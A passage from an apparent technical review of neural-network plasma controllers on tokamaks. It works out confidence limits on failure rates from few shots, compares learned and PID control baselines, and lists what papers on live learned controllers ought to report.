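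The length of the control windows is a further limit. If each of 11 takeovers on EXL-50U lasted 200 milliseconds, as in shot 20177, the policy controlled the plasma for 2.2 seconds in total. Even with no failure in that time, the failure rate $\lambda$ could be fairly high. If failures occur at a constant rate, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence for a total time $T$ is

$$\lambda_{max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

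For 2.2 seconds, this is about 1.4 failures per second. To show that the chance of a failure during a 400-second ITER burn is below 1 per cent, a team would need about 33 hours of failure-free control, equal to 300 full burns or 600,000 windows of 200 milliseconds.

### What a reported zero is worth

When a paper states that an event never happened in $n$ comparable shots, readers can calculate how common the event might still be. If its true chance per shot is $p$ and the shots are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

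$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Shots without the event | Highest true rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With a true rate of 24 per cent, a team would still see 11 clean shots in a row about one time in 20.

The calculation applies only to an event the team looked for and reported as absent. In the second HL-3 campaign, none of the three plasmas under the policy disrupted, so the limit for disruptions is 63 per cent. The 11 DIII-D magnetic-control shots give no limit for interventions, because Subbotin and colleagues do not state that there were none.

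The EXL-50U result is less clear. If Xing and colleagues reported every takeover, there were at least 11 without a loss of vertical control, and the limit is 24 per cent per window. If they counted only the successful takeovers, the calculation is invalid. Either way, the claim covers vertical control and not how often a voltage limit acted. The seven shots compared with PID should not replace the 11, because the team selected them from the larger group.

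The shots may also be less independent than the formula assumes, because a wrong sensor calibration can affect every shot in a session. Eleven clean shots on one day then count as only one test for this kind of fault, and the upper limit on the probability of a faulty day is 95 per cent. Spreading the shots over several sessions would give better evidence than adding more on the same day.

A small number of failures leaves just as much uncertainty. If the four shots that Tracey and colleagues report were the only attempts, the one disruption among them would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.6 to 81 per cent for the true disruption rate.

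A claim that a controller needed no tuning concerns how the network was prepared, and does not establish that no clamp, interlock or operator acted during the shot. Degrave and colleagues ran their policies on TCV without adjusting the network's weights after training, and Subbotin and colleagues make a similar claim for DIII-D. The same caution applies to the US Department of Energy's claim about manual tuning in the tearing-mode experiment, since a power limit set by hand restricted the policy in shot 193277.

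### Comparison with ordinary operation

A failure rate under learned control is useful only when compared with the rate for similar shots without it. The best published baseline is from EXL-50U. In a survey of its shots 15504 to 15755, 38 per cent of the plasmas disrupted, and about 29 per cent of all the shots ended in a vertical displacement event (VDE).

These 11 takeovers without a VDE are only weak evidence that the policy is safer than ordinary control, because the 29 per cent VDE rate applies to whole shots and the policy ran for a fraction of each. If each takeover had a 29 per cent chance of a VDE, 11 without one would happen by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. But suppose VDEs are spread evenly over 500 milliseconds, the length of the PID examples that Xing and colleagues show. A 200-millisecond window would then contain two-fifths of them, so the chance per takeover would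 be about 12 per cent, and 11 takeovers without a VDE would happen by luck about one time in four.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A plasma that reaches the handover has already survived the start of the shot, and the team may have picked fairly stable plasmas for the test. The survey also ended more than 4,000 shots before shot 20177. It included hydrogen-boron, H-mode and heating experiments, which may have been harder or easier than the plasmas under the policy. A fair comparison would test PID and the network in random order, in the same kind of plasma and over the same part of the shot.

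Neither Tracey and colleagues nor Subbotin and colleagues give a disruption rate for ordinary operation of their machine. The DIII-D tearing-mode experiment has comparison shots from the same session, and nearly all of them disrupted, but the team had deliberately chosen unstable conditions, so these shots do not represent ordinary operation.

### What a paper should report

The TCV ramp-down experiment of 2025 comes closest to a complete account, though its network did not run during the shots. The team listed every shot, including the failures and the debugging shots. A paper on a live learned controller could do the same in a one-page table or a data file. It should include at least:

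1. Every shot in which the team planned to use the network, including those that ended before the handover, with the reason.
2. The version of the network in each shot, and any change to its settings between shots.
3. The planned and actual times at which the network took and gave up control.
4. The protective layers that were active, with their thresholds, and any that the team had switched off.
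5. For each command limit, the number of separate episodes, their total duration, and the largest difference between the requested and delivered output. Time at the ends of the network's own output range should be a separate entry.
6. The number of cycles in which a check refused an input or output, with the cause.
7. Every unplanned return to classical control, early ramp-down, mitigation, interlock trip and operator abort, with its time and trigger, and whether later analysis confirmed that the response was necessary.
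8. How each plasma ended, including disruptions within a fixed time after the network gave up control, and the plasma current at that moment.
9. The same figures for comparable shots under the classical controller.
10. An explicit zero for each kind of event that the team checked for and did not find.
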